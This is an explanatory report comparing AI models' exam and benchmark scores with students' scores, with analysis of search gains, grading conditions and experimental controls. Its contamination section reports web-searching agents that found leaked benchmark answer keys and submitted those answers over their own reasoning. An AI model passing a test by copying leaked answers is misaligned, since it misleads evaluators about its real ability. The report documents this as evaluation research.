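For *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) gave ChatGPT a University of Tübingen examination on algorithms and data structures. The examination's source file was pure text, including the code that drew its figures, so ChatGPT could attempt every question. On 16 February 2023, the day of the examination, they entered the questions in 19 separate conversations. They used the default version, which ran on GPT-3.5 and had no web search, and asked only for short, precise answers. They copied the answers by hand onto an exam sheet under the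 name Chatama Gopelte. Ten teaching assistants, each responsible for one exercise, marked it along with the scripts of about 200 students.

ChatGPT scored 20.5 out of 40, where 20 was a pass and the average student scored about 24. One marker had overlooked a partial mistake, and correcting it would have lowered ChatGPT's score to exactly 20. The researchers later gave the same paper to ChatGPT running on GPT-4, which scored 24, but the marking of that script was not blind.

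Each student could bring one side of handwritten notes, which ChatGPT did not have. But universities worldwide teach the same algorithms, and solved exercises on them are easy to find online. ChatGPT's training text could not have included that day's questions, but it probably included many similar ones. Bordt and von Luxburg therefore caution that the pass doesn't imply the understanding of computer science one would expect from a human who passed.

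The other blind test was larger and used GPT-4. In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues entered 33 fictitious students for psychology examinations at the University of Reading (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). The university's IT staff created the students' accounts, and the researchers submitted 63 scripts across five modules, covering all three years of the degree. Some exams required four short answers in two and a half hours, and others required a 1,500-word essay in eight hours. The researchers used one simple prompt for each type of exam and submitted GPT-4's answers almost unchanged, without discarding any.

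The markers, who were lecturers and trained doctoral students, flagged only four of the 63 scripts as suspicious, leaving 94% undetected. Only two of their reports mentioned AI.

British universities divide marks into classes about ten percentage points wide, and GPT-4's grades were on average just over half a class higher than the students'. Its median was higher in four of the five modules, and only 16% of students scored above GPT-4's median for their module. Scarfe and colleagues also drew random groups of student scripts, each as large as the group of GPT-4 scripts in that module, and compared the medians. Across 100,000 draws, GPT-4's median was higher nearly every time in four modules, 19% of the time in the final-year module, and 83.4% of the time across all modules. The final-year result rests on three GPT-4 scripts, so it's weak evidence that GPT-4 struggled with more advanced work.

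The students took these examinations at home, unsupervised, and could consult their course materials, books, academic papers and the internet. The study doesn't state whether GPT-4 could search, so the students may have had more outside help than the model did, the opposite of the usual complaint about fairness. Some students may also have used ChatGPT, although the university prohibited it. Scarfe and colleagues could not measure this but thought it was probably widespread. If so, GPT-4's grades were compared partly with those of work done using ChatGPT, and the students' average might have been lower without it. The grade comparisons also leave out the four flagged scripts, which in practice could have led to misconduct proceedings.

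### Questions drawn from many courses

A single exam may happen to suit a model. Two other studies reduced this risk by covering dozens of courses. For *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked lecturers at New York University Abu Dhabi for ten questions from each course and three randomly chosen student answers to each question. They added three answers from ChatGPT, shuffled the six sets, labelled them only "Submission 1" to "Submission 6", and gave them to three graders.

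ChatGPT did as well as the students or better in nine of the 32 courses, including data structures, biopsychology and an introduction to public policy. None of the nine was in mathematics or economics. The students scored significantly higher in the other 23 courses. For some of the nine, "as well as" means only that the researchers found no statistically significant gap, and with ten questions per course they could easily have missed a modest one.

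*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* covers more questions but has no student scores for comparison. It uses 5,579 questions from past examinations, assignments and exercise sessions in 50 courses at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The questions are in English and French, and 62% are multiple choice.

The researchers asked GPT-4 each question using eight prompting methods. It got 55.9% right when they simply asked the question and 65.1% when they told it to reason before answering. Taking the most frequent of the eight answers raised the score only to 65.8%. At least one of the eight was correct for 85.1% of the questions. GPT-4 couldn't have scored 85.1% by itself, but a student who knew enough to recognise the right answer among the eight could have done so with its help.

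Multiple-choice answers were marked against an answer key, and GPT-4 marked the open answers on a four-point scale. Teaching staff also marked a sample of the open answers, and GPT-4's marks were about 2.75% higher than theirs on average. This bias is small compared with the effect of changing the pass mark. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 would have passed 89% of the courses if the pass mark were 50%, 68% if it were 60% and 38% if it were 70%. On open questions, it would have passed 77% of the courses at a pass mark of 50%, with a similar decline at higher pass marks.

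The researchers also grouped the courses by programme and combined both types of question:

| Programme | Courses passed at 50% | Courses passed at 60% | Courses passed at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, first year | 80.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Life science, first year | 85.7% | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| Physics, bachelor's | 100.0% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Computer science, bachelor's | 91.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
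| Computer science, master's | 100.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Data science, master's | 90.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% |

These percentages cover only the sampled courses, which made up between a third and two-thirds of each programme's required courses, and they exclude project work. A student normally has to pass every compulsory course, so even the 83.3% in the computer science master's would leave some courses to retake.

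### The Tokyo and Kyoto entrance examinations

The scores from Japan show how fast models have improved since then. They come mainly from LifePrompt, a Tokyo company that has tested chatbots on university entrance examinations since July 2023. Its head, Satoshi Endo, presented the tests to Tokyo's metropolitan education council. In his slides, *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力* (Endo, 2025), he says that LifePrompt builds AI agents for other companies and prepares their data for use with AI. He concludes from the tests that anyone can now cheaply hire a mind of University of Tokyo standard. The company therefore has a commercial interest in high scores, although it published the early failures too.

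Applicants to the University of Tokyo take a national examination, the Common Test, in January and the university's own papers in February. GPT-4 fell short of the minimum passing score on the university's examination when LifePrompt tested it in 2024. According to a Kyodo news agency report in The Straits Times, o1, an early OpenAI model designed to reason at length before answering, reached the passing score for the first time in 2025. A company official gives a slightly different history in Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026), saying that ChatGPT had not come within the passing range "last year". He also says that the rise to the top score took two years, so he may have meant 2024.

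In 2026 LifePrompt used GPT-5.2 Thinking and gave it the questions as images. Its scores on the two universities' examinations were higher than those of the best successful applicants:

| Examination, 2026 | ChatGPT | Best human entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, natural sciences (out of 550) | 503 | 453 |
| Tokyo, humanities and social sciences (out of 550) | 452 | 434 |
| Kyoto, medicine | 1,176 | 1,098 |
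| Kyoto, law | 771 | 734 |

The human score of 453 comes from Natural Sciences III, the medical track and the hardest to enter. Scores improved most in mathematics, from o1's 38 out of 120 on the science paper in 2025 to GPT-5.2's 120. Ten years earlier, the Todai Robot project had abandoned its attempt to enter the same university.

LifePrompt also tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* (2026) reports that the OpenAI and Google models both beat the top entrant in Natural Sciences III, but Claude evidently did not. Gemini scored about 460 points in the humanities, slightly more than ChatGPT, according to VietNamNet's *ChatGPT vượt điểm thí sinh thật trong kỳ thi đầu vào* (2026). All three models beat the best human entrants in every faculty at Kyoto.

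Teachers from Kawai Juku, a large chain of preparatory schools, marked the written answers. They are very experienced with such papers, but Asia Business Daily describes the test as a joint study by LifePrompt and Kawai Juku, so the markers were not independent of it. It is unclear whether they knew which scripts came from a machine.

LifePrompt blocked ChatGPT's access to search engines for at least part of the Common Test in January, according to Inquirer's *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*. ChatGPT scored 97% across 15 subjects, with full marks in nine and its lowest mark, 90%, in Japanese. In the subjects that applicants for one of Tokyo's humanities tracks usually choose, its score rose from 66% in 2024 to 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026. LifePrompt published these results within days of the examination, which IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university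 entrance exams* (2026) places on the weekend before its 21 January report.

LifePrompt may well have turned search off for the universities' own papers too, but this is not established. It announced those results on 27 April, two months after the examination, and by then a model with search could have found published solutions.

A second test of the Tokyo papers makes that possibility unlikely. *【東進調査】2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る。* (2026) is a release from Nagase, the company that runs the Toshin preparatory schools. Nagase tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on 25 and 26 February, as soon as each day's papers ended, because questions and answers soon circulate online. Nagase doesn't state whether the models could search, but few solutions would have been online yet. All three models scored more than 80% on the arts and science papers, and Claude came close to 90%.

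Nagase's own staff marked the answers against solutions they had written that day. The company also develops AI teaching materials, so it too benefits from publicity about AI. However, it reached much the same conclusion as LifePrompt with different markers and some different models. The ranking of the models is less certain, because Claude did best in Nagase's test, but ChatGPT scored higher than an earlier version of Claude in LifePrompt's.

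All of these are entrance papers, which test what applicants should have learned by the end of school. Some of the questions are very hard, but answering them does not show that a model could pass the university's degree papers in subjects such as organic chemistry or constitutional law.

### Other examinations since 2025

In the spring of 2025, professors at the University of Maryland's law school gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 eight of their final exams, and it earned grades from B to A+. Students taking a law final usually have to work out which legal rules apply to an invented set of events, so reciting the rules isn't enough to do well.

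In medicine, the clearest recent figure comes from the University of Tokyo's *東京大学 松尾・岩澤研究室、医療現場のDXの実現を目指し日本語版医療特化型LLMを開発し、対話型AIサービスを公開* (2026), which announces a Japanese-language medical model that scored 93.3% on a benchmark based on the 2025 national licensing examination for doctors. It did better than OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. The developers reported the result for their own model. The examination covers much of what medical students learn, but it does not assess how they treat patients on a ward.

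In November 2026, a newspaper tested AI systems on South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test, the national university entrance examination. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 questions in English reading and mathematics correctly, in an estimated time of under five minutes. The free version of Perplexity, a search-based AI service, got 71 right. The free version of ChatGPT got all 28 English questions right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics.

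The mathematics score was about 70%, far below what a paid version of ChatGPT had achieved on the harder Tokyo paper months before. Saying that "ChatGPT can pass the examination" therefore means little without the version and settings. Jung checked the answers against the official key, so lenient marking was not a concern, but the newspaper did not give the models equal time, settings or tools. The test is fair evidence that Claude Opus 5.5 can answer such questions, but poor evidence for ranking the three products or for what any of them could do without search.

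### Conditions of the main tests

| Test | Result | Could the model search? | Who graded | Blind? | Students compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and von Luxburg: Tübingen algorithms paper, 2023 | GPT-3.5: 20.5 of 40 | No | Ten teaching assistants | Yes | About 200 on the same course, with one page of notes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues: 32 Abu Dhabi courses, 2023 | ChatGPT: level with students or better in 9 | Not stated | Three graders per course | Answers shuffled and numbered | Three random student answers per question |
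| *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*: 50 EPFL courses, 2024 | GPT-4: 65.8% | Not stated | Answer key, and GPT-4 for open questions | No | None |
| Scarfe and colleagues: five Reading modules, 2023 | GPT-4: above the student median in 4 | Not stated | The university's usual markers | Yes | 1,134 student scripts, internet available |
| Inquirer: LifePrompt's Common Test, 2026 | ChatGPT: 97% | No | Not stated | Not stated | None |
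| The Straits Times: LifePrompt's Tokyo and Kyoto papers, 2026 | GPT-5.2: above the top entrants | Not stated | Kawai Juku teachers for written answers | Not stated | Best successful applicants |
| Nagase: Tokyo papers, 2026 | Three models: above 80% | Not stated, but run straight after the examination | The company's staff | Not stated | None, only the usual pass line |
| Jung: Korean entrance examination, 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5: 74 of 74 | Not controlled | Reporter, with the official key | Not applicable | None |

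The best-controlled tests used models that are now several generations old. The high scores of 2026 come from two companies and a newspaper, none of which is known to have used blind markers. Even so, lenient marking is unlikely to explain results this large. It might add a few points to an essay, but ChatGPT finished 50 points ahead of the best entrant in the sciences, and mathematics answers leave markers less discretion.

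### What pass marks, averages and top scores support

A pass shows that the candidate met the university's minimum standard. ChatGPT's score of 20.5 in Tübingen supports the claim that it would have passed that examination, but it lost nearly half the marks and scored nothing on one of the ten exercises. The pass therefore doesn't show that it knew the syllabus.

The pass mark is also partly a matter of convention. At EPFL, GPT-4's answers would have passed every sampled course in the physics bachelor's with a pass mark of 50%, but only a third of them with a pass mark of 70%. In Tokyo, the score needed for admission depends on how well other applicants do, because the university has a limited number of places. Nagase puts the lowest successful score at around 60% in a typical year. A model that scored 65% would be admitted in most years, but the same model might be rejected in a year with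 stronger applicants.

A class average describes only the students who took that exam. GPT-4's 24 points in Tübingen matched the average of about 200 people who had taken the course and brought a page of notes, but the same score might be well above average in a weaker class. An AI system and a student with the same total can also have very different abilities. GPT-3.5 gave a very good answer on dynamic programming (solving problems by combining solutions to smaller ones), which the students found hard. It did badly on questions that asked for the steps of standard algorithms, which were among the easiest for the students. Someone who saw only a total close to the class average could therefore underestimate it on the first kind of question and overestimate it on the second.

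The Reading averages also suggest that GPT-4 could produce good answers to these questions consistently, which a single script with the same mark wouldn't have shown. All 63 scripts came from this one model, so they resemble repeated attempts by one candidate more than the work of 63 people. Their marks clustered near the upper end of the students' range in most modules.

Early in 2023, Caplan bet that no AI would be able to earn A's on five out of six of his midterms by January 2029. GPT-4 earned an A on his new midterm a few months later. The result was striking, partly because Caplan had a financial interest in giving it a lower grade, but the bet required consistent A's, so one was not enough to decide it.

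Beating the top human score is the strongest comparison with people, but it applies only to the total. ChatGPT lost 98 of the 550 marks in the University of Tokyo's humanities examination. News On Japan's *ChatGPT Outperforms Top Applicants of Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* gives its world history score as 15 out of 60. If LifePrompt included that paper in the total, it accounts for 45 of the 98 lost marks, and ChatGPT scored about 89% on the rest. Almost any serious applicant to a history course would probably have written better history answers. ChatGPT still came first overall because the university adds the subject scores together.

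ChatGPT's 120 out of 120 in mathematics shows that it could do everything on the paper, but not how much harder a paper it could have handled. A much better system would get the same score. When several models get full marks, as all three did on Nagase's mathematics paper for arts applicants, their scores no longer show any difference in ability between them.

### Where models still lose marks

Mathematics was the most obvious weakness in 2023. Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest gap between ChatGPT and the students on questions involving mathematics, followed by trick questions. At EPFL, GPT-4 did worst in courses with mathematical derivations and better in courses that required code or text. The Tokyo results suggest that, at least for the best models, mathematics is largely no longer a weakness on entrance-level examinations.

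GPT-4 scored lower on harder questions at EPFL. Among bachelor's questions that lecturers had rated for difficulty, its accuracy was 38 percentage points lower on the "very hard" ones than on the "very easy" ones. In Abu Dhabi, Ibrahim and colleagues measured the gap between ChatGPT and students, and found it smaller on questions at the highest levels of knowledge and thinking than on those at intermediate levels. On questions that required creativity, ChatGPT averaged 7.5 and the students 7.9. This is compatible with the EPFL result, which compares absolute scores, because demanding questions lower students' marks too. A model can therefore do worse on them and still score closer to the students.

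Problems with figures have lasted longer. In Tübingen, ChatGPT answered hardly any of the questions that required it to draw a graph, a diagram of points joined by lines. One of its answers contained many loops, although the correct answer could not contain any. Three years later, Nagase reported that models still had trouble reading information from diagrams. When one of the Tokyo questions asked for a drawing of a region on a plane, Claude worked out the necessary formulas but did not draw the region.

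A model that misreads a diagram has misunderstood the question, but one that derives the right formulas and then cannot draw the region may only lack a suitable drawing tool, such as a plotting program, which a developer could provide. The candidate loses the marks either way, so an examination mark doesn't distinguish between the two failures.

The models' most surprising weakness is in history answers, given how much history they have processed. In both Japanese tests, they appeared to have difficulty selecting and organising material. News On Japan attributes the score of 15 out of 60 to poorly organised written responses despite extensive knowledge. The Japanese history paper in Nagase's test gave candidates historical sources and required them to explain the period in historians' terms, but the models tended only to summarise the sources. VietNamNet also reports that the models in LifePrompt's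 test could not yet write smoothly connected Japanese prose.

Models have done well on other essay examinations, including GPT-4 on psychology essays at Reading in 2023 and o3 on the Maryland law finals. The difference may be partly due to how examiners allocate marks. A marker with a broad rubric can reward a fluent, relevant essay, while a marking scheme that gives points for particular facts and connections gives none for fluency. The low world history score also comes from one set of markers judging one model's answers. Nagase's staff might mark the same answers more generously, and a comparison with human scores on that paper would show how much of the 45-mark loss was due to the difficulty of the questions.

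## How much search changes the score

Most of the results in the previous section are single scores for one model on one examination, so they can't show how much of the score came from looking things up. To measure this, an examiner has to test the same model with and without search. A fair comparison with students requires testing them both ways too.

### Four scores instead of two

In an invented example, a model and a class of students sit two equivalent papers, one closed-book and one with web search. The search gain is the difference between the two marks, each out of 100:

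| | Without search | With search | Search gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 78 | 84 | 6 |
| Students (average) | 62 | 75 | 13 |
| Model's lead | 16 | 9 | |

The model leads the students by 16 points when neither can search and by 9 points when both can. Comparing the model with search to the students without it would exaggerate its lead, putting it at 22 points.

The students gained more from search, partly because they had more to gain. They lost 38 marks closed-book, while the model lost only 22. If *c* is the closed-book score and *o* the score with search, the share of missed marks that search recovered is:

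(*o* − *c*) / (100 − *c*)

This is 34% for the students and 27% for the model, so the students still did better, but not by a factor of two.

A search gain is also a net figure. If the model's papers had 100 one-mark questions, search might have corrected ten answers and spoiled four. When the model answers the same *n* questions both ways, and search corrects *b* answers and spoils *d*, the standard error of the gain in percentage points is roughly:

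100 × √(*b* + *d* − (*b* − *d*)²/*n*) / *n*

With *b* = 10, *d* = 4 and *n* = 100, this comes to 3.7 points. The 95% margin is about seven points either way, so a gain of six could be due to chance. Many university exam papers have far fewer than 100 questions, so one paper will rarely measure a modest search gain well.

### Questions that defeat simple search

One way to limit how much search helps is to choose questions that a search engine can't answer by itself. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) did this for school science in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*. They collected 7,787 multiple-choice questions, written for pupils aged about 8 to 13, as the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. They ran two of Aristo's simplest components, the sentence-matching retrieval solver and the word-association solver, on every question. The 2,590 questions that both solvers got wrong became the hard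 set.

The hard set left out a question about what a barometer measures, because many web sentences state that barometers measure air pressure. It included a question about which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it. The answer is lustre, but the researchers found no sentence that said so. The word-association solver chose wrongly because "mineral" occurs unusually often near "hardness", one of the wrong options.

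The two programs score almost nothing on the hard set because of how the researchers chose its questions, so the results of other systems are more informative. Seven of them scored between 20% and 27% on the hard set, where guessing gives 25%. On the easier questions, six of the seven scored between 50% and 63%.

The researchers also gathered 14 million science sentences from the web, and a sample suggested that these mentioned relevant knowledge for about 95% of the hard questions. For example, one question was about how a rocket's mass and weight change once it escapes Earth's gravity. No sentence described that rocket, but one explained that a person who went to the Moon would keep the same mass but have a different weight. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) likewise found that simple retrieval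 returned irrelevant sentences even though the collection often contained enough supporting text.

One style of searching therefore failed on the hard set. A search engine that looks for sentences resembling the question will miss two sentences that each match part of it and together explain the answer. A present-day model can write a separate query for each part. By 2019, the full Aristo system was already answering most of the hard questions correctly.

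In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that its full name describes as "Google-proof". In their tests, specialists who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject got 65% of the questions right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could use the whole web and spent over half an hour on each question on average. Guessing would give 25%. This is strong evidence that search can't replace understanding on every kind of question, at least when people do the searching.

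Models have since improved so much that GPQA is of little use for evaluating them. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three web-searching agents from the company Perplexity and found that their GPQA scores hardly changed without web access, so the agents could evidently answer most of the questions from stored knowledge and reasoning. Evaluators usually retire a test when the best models score too high for it to separate them. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, now lists GPQA's best-known subset among the "legacy evaluations" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. GPQA is also absent from the nine launch benchmarks for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that thezvi listed in late November 2026 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

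### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 specialist-written questions in more than a hundred fields, from mathematics to the social sciences. Developers have often reported scores on it both with and without tools, though it isn't a university examination.

xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, scored 25.4% without tools. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, give its score with web access as 38.6%, a gain of 13.2 points. They also mention 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, but this version runs several agents at once, so its advantage over the plain model without tools combines search with much more computation. Han and colleagues give Grok 4 Heavy 50.7%, probably because some reports leave out the questions with images. Anyone who subtracted 25.4 from 50.7 would get an apparent search gain of 25 points,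 nearly twice the gain for the same model.

Even the 13.2 points may not come entirely from search. Developers often count code execution among a model's tools, and it helps with different questions than search does. In the Korean newspaper test that Jung reported, Claude Opus 5.5, by its own account, used Python on two probability questions to list every possible combination and check its answers, which didn't require search. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to report four scores: with no tools, with code only, with search only and with both.

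Wang and colleagues changed only web search. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, where some of them work, on six sets of medical questions. One set had 149 questions from HLE. They also recorded how often the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer.

| Question set | Search off | Search on | Search gain (points) | Missed marks recovered | Questions with a leaked answer |
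|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing questions) | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 21% | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 36% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 11% | 3.0% |
| HLE, medical questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 11% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 17% | 0.9% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance questions) | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 54% | 24.3% |

The agent got 37 of the HLE questions right with search and 23 without, a gain of 9.4 points. Even with search, it missed three-quarters of them. On the licensing questions, which are the closest of the six to a normal professional examination, the agent would have passed comfortably with or without search.

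*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports similar gains on HLE for some newer models. It counts a question as correct if the model gets it right in at least one of four attempts. By this measure, tools added 5.8 points for MiniMax M2.5, 8.0 for Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6. Seed 2.0 scored 50.2% without tools. The gains were much larger on BrowseComp, a benchmark designed to require long web searches. Tools added 28.5 points there for MiniMax M2.5 and 49.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Because the gain depends on the questions as well as the model, an examiner cannot correct for search by subtracting a fixed number of points from a model's score.

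Researchers describe the role of search on HLE differently. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) calls it minor because the questions often need expert reasoning that no retrieved page supplies. Han and colleagues call retrieval a major driver of accuracy, and one of their agents roughly tripled its score when it could search. These descriptions can both fit the same result, since a model that rises from 7% to 21% has tripled its score but gained only 14 points, and it still fails most of the questions.

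Search can also lower a score. In another *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, the researchers gave six models a fixed collection of documents to search, after removing every document that supported a correct answer and leaving irrelevant and misleading ones. The models' average score fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it, and MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%. A sensible examinee who found nothing useful would have given the same answer as without search. The collection was unusually bad, so searching the real web would rarely lower scores this much, but it could have a milder effect of the same kind on obscure questions.

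The way the models searched helps explain the result. In the logs of a related test where the supporting documents were available, more than half of the models' queries started from a name or idea that the model had produced itself rather than retrieved. When a search did return supporting evidence, the models used it less than a third of the time. They often seemed to guess an answer from stored knowledge and then look for confirmation. A searching model therefore contributes more itself than critics assume if they think it simply finds its answers on the web, though its research skills may be weaker than its admirers believe.

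### When search finds the answer key

Some of the gain from search may come from search-time contamination. Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured this in 2025 by recording every source that the three Perplexity agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if any source retrieved for it was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data and models.

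The agents each found such copies for about 3.4% of the HLE questions (80 to 86 questions). The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 2% to 4% on GPQA. In one logged case, an agent calculated a wrong answer, then found a different one in a copy of HLE and submitted that instead, which was marked correct.

On HLE, one agent was over ten percentage points more accurate on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and another was about 20 points more accurate. This gap alone does not prove that copying helped, since the contaminated questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran those questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%.

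A loss of 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the score on the whole examination by only about half a point, though that can still matter on a ranking where leading models are close together. On HLE, switching search off lowered the agents' scores far more than blocking Hugging Face did, so the copies on that site explain only a little of the search gain.

Other websites may contain answers too. Han and colleagues also limited the agents to pages published before each benchmark's release. Those pages should have been enough to answer the questions, but scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with the whole web, especially for one agent on HLE. Some of the later pages were probably copies or discussions of the questions, although others may have explained the subject better. The date filter was also imperfect, because some pages have no recorded publication date.

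Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the 3.4% is not a general rate for AI systems. The researchers suspected that those agents' search tools couldn't read the site's data previews.

Wang and colleagues looked for leaks on any website and distinguished between search results whose addresses suggest a benchmark, pages with the question or its source but no answer, and pages with both the question and the answer. Only the last kind consistently helped the agent. Its current answer to the MedMCQA questions was correct 19% of the time before such a page appeared and 79% of the time immediately afterwards. In an example from MedQA, the agent abandoned its own reasoning after finding the answer on a page of the homework-help site Chegg, which a student with web access could also have found.

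Their counts allow a rough estimate of how much these leaks added to each search gain. The agent found leaked answers to three of the 149 HLE questions and got all three right. Even if it would have missed all three without the leaks, they added only two of the 9.4 points. It also found leaked answers to 507 of the 2,089 MedMCQA questions and got about 95% of them right. If it would have matched its closed-book score of 72% on these questions without the leaks, they added about five of the 14.9 points. Both estimates could be too low, because the detection method missed about a sixth of the known leaks when people checked it on one question set.

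Wang and colleagues themselves estimate the inflation on HLE at up to 4%. This appears to be the gap between the agent's overall score and its score on questions where no benchmark address came up. The estimate is weaker because it assumes the two groups of questions are equally hard.

Frequent leaks don't necessarily raise a score by much. Gemini Deep Research, a Google agent, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks are unlikely to have added more than two points. However, the 97% may be inflated too, because websites have copied these questions for years and the model may have seen them in training. A closed-book score on a widely copied examination is not a clean baseline for measuring what search adds.

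Restricting the agent to reputable sources helps prevent answer leaks on only some examinations. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search mainly curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the same 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

NIST, the US standards agency, adds that the answers to a test based on past events may be available online even if nobody has published the test. For example, an agent told to fix a real bug from an old version of a program may find the original repair. A law lecturer who disguises a decided case as an examination question runs the same risk, since a student or a model with web access might find the judgment.

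### Students with the whole internet

Some universities already let students use the internet in examinations. In *When Chatting Isn't Cheating*, Joyner, Beda and colleagues studied two courses in Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science. Students could consult anything online during the examinations, including ChatGPT from late 2022, but could not contact other people. Monitoring software recorded each student's screen and the web addresses they visited.

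Average scores on almost the same questions did not rise after ChatGPT's release. In the summer and autumn of 2023, between 6% and 34% of students visited an AI site during an examination, depending on the course and term. These students' median score was the same as the other students' in one examination and about 1 to 4.5 percentage points lower in the other five.

Weaker students might have been more likely to use AI, which would hide a real benefit. Joyner and colleagues therefore looked at students who had used it in only one of their course's two examinations. In the first course, 92 such students averaged 82.6% with AI and 81.6% without it. In the second course, such students scored one or two points lower with AI. AI did not appear to give students a large advantage, at least with the chatbots of 2023.

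Students who used more of the web scored hardly any better either. In the first course, students opened an average of 32 web addresses in one examination and 37 in the other. The correlations between the number of addresses and the score were 0.08 and 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. More than half of the visits in the first examination were to the course's own lectures and forum, which means many students were using the internet to look up course material.

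Time pressure may be part of the reason. Both courses asked students to judge each answer option separately, which meant 150 true-or-false decisions in two hours or 110 in 90 minutes. That left less than 50 seconds for each, including reading the question. The software also blocked copying and pasting, and some students lost time photographing their screens and converting the pictures to text for ChatGPT.

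Joyner and colleagues watched 20 recordings of students whom the software had flagged for AI use. Eight had used ChatGPT throughout. Five of these mostly accepted its answers and averaged four points below the class average. The other three checked its answers against the textbook, lectures or Google and scored slightly above average. Five students in the second course used ChatGPT only occasionally and averaged 8% above their classmates. The groups are far too small to show that checking caused the better scores, and students who know the material are also better at spotting a wrong answer.

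The Georgia Tech study measures what AI tools added for students who already had the web. It does not show how much search itself raised their scores, because nobody took the examinations closed-book. Its students were also adults with technical backgrounds, some of them taking a course on AI, so they do not represent students in general. The GPQA result also lacks a closed-book comparison. It shows that skilled people with the web still scored far below specialists, but not what those skilled people would have scored without it.

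### Controls for a fair comparison

An examiner who wanted all four scores could write two equivalent papers, A and B. Half the students would take A closed-book and B with search, and the other half would do the reverse, so any difference in difficulty between the papers would cancel out. The model can answer both papers under both rules, as long as each run starts with no record of the others.

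The examiner should also give the model each paper several times, because its answers vary, and report the average score. Reporting the best attempt would be misleading, since a student gets only one. In *Beyond Confidence*, an open model scored 25.6% on HLE with one attempt per question, but would have scored 49.0% if a question counted as correct whenever any of several attempts was right. That difference is larger than any of the search gains on HLE above.

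The questions have to be new and stay unpublished until every run is over. Other protections are weaker. Some benchmark developers add a distinctive string of characters to their files so that AI companies can recognise the files and exclude them from training text, but Han and colleagues found that people who reposted HLE and GPQA had sometimes removed it. Access restrictions on the original files also fail once someone uploads an open copy.

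*LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 questions that each depend on something published within the previous 90 days, and every model it tested scored below 2% on them without search. These questions measure searching effectively because stored knowledge is almost useless. A university exam has a different purpose, so it should ask new questions about established material. Knowing the subject then still helps, and only the answer key is missing from the web.

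The examiner also needs a complete log of the model's queries, the pages it opened and any code it ran, to tell whether it used a textbook page or a leaked answer. Commercial agents often show only a summary and a list of addresses, which makes the source of an answer hard to check. Addresses can also wrongly suggest that a student used AI. In six of the 20 Georgia Tech recordings, the student had only opened a reading on a site with AI features or left ChatGPT open in another window.

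Equal access requires the students and the model to have the same page limit, search engine and blocked sites. Wang and colleagues recommend a closed collection of documents for comparing agents. This would also suit students and make leaks easier to prevent, though it would be less realistic than the open web. The rules on code and calculators should also match, or the comparison will mix help from search with help from computation.

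Equal time is harder to define. A model can finish a paper in minutes, as Claude Opus 5.5 apparently did in the Korean test, so a two-hour limit that forces students to ration their searches may not restrict a model. The page limit would do more to equalise the search. Examiners could also give students enough time to read what they find, because a rushed open-book paper mostly measures what they already know.

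Finally, the markers should not know which scripts came from the model or which examinees could search. Typing out all the scripts in the same format would hide the handwriting, but an answer that cites a web page would still show that its author could search. The examiner could ask examinees to list their sources on a separate sheet and keep it from the markers until they have finished.

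## Whether AI systems can complete courses and degrees

Besides examinations, a degree involves coursework over several months, learning that carries over from one term to the next, laboratory work, group work and oral presentations. Students also have to choose and attend courses. Researchers have studied coursework more than the rest because much of it is text that they can paste into a chatbot.

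### ChatGPT's estimated grade in a physics course

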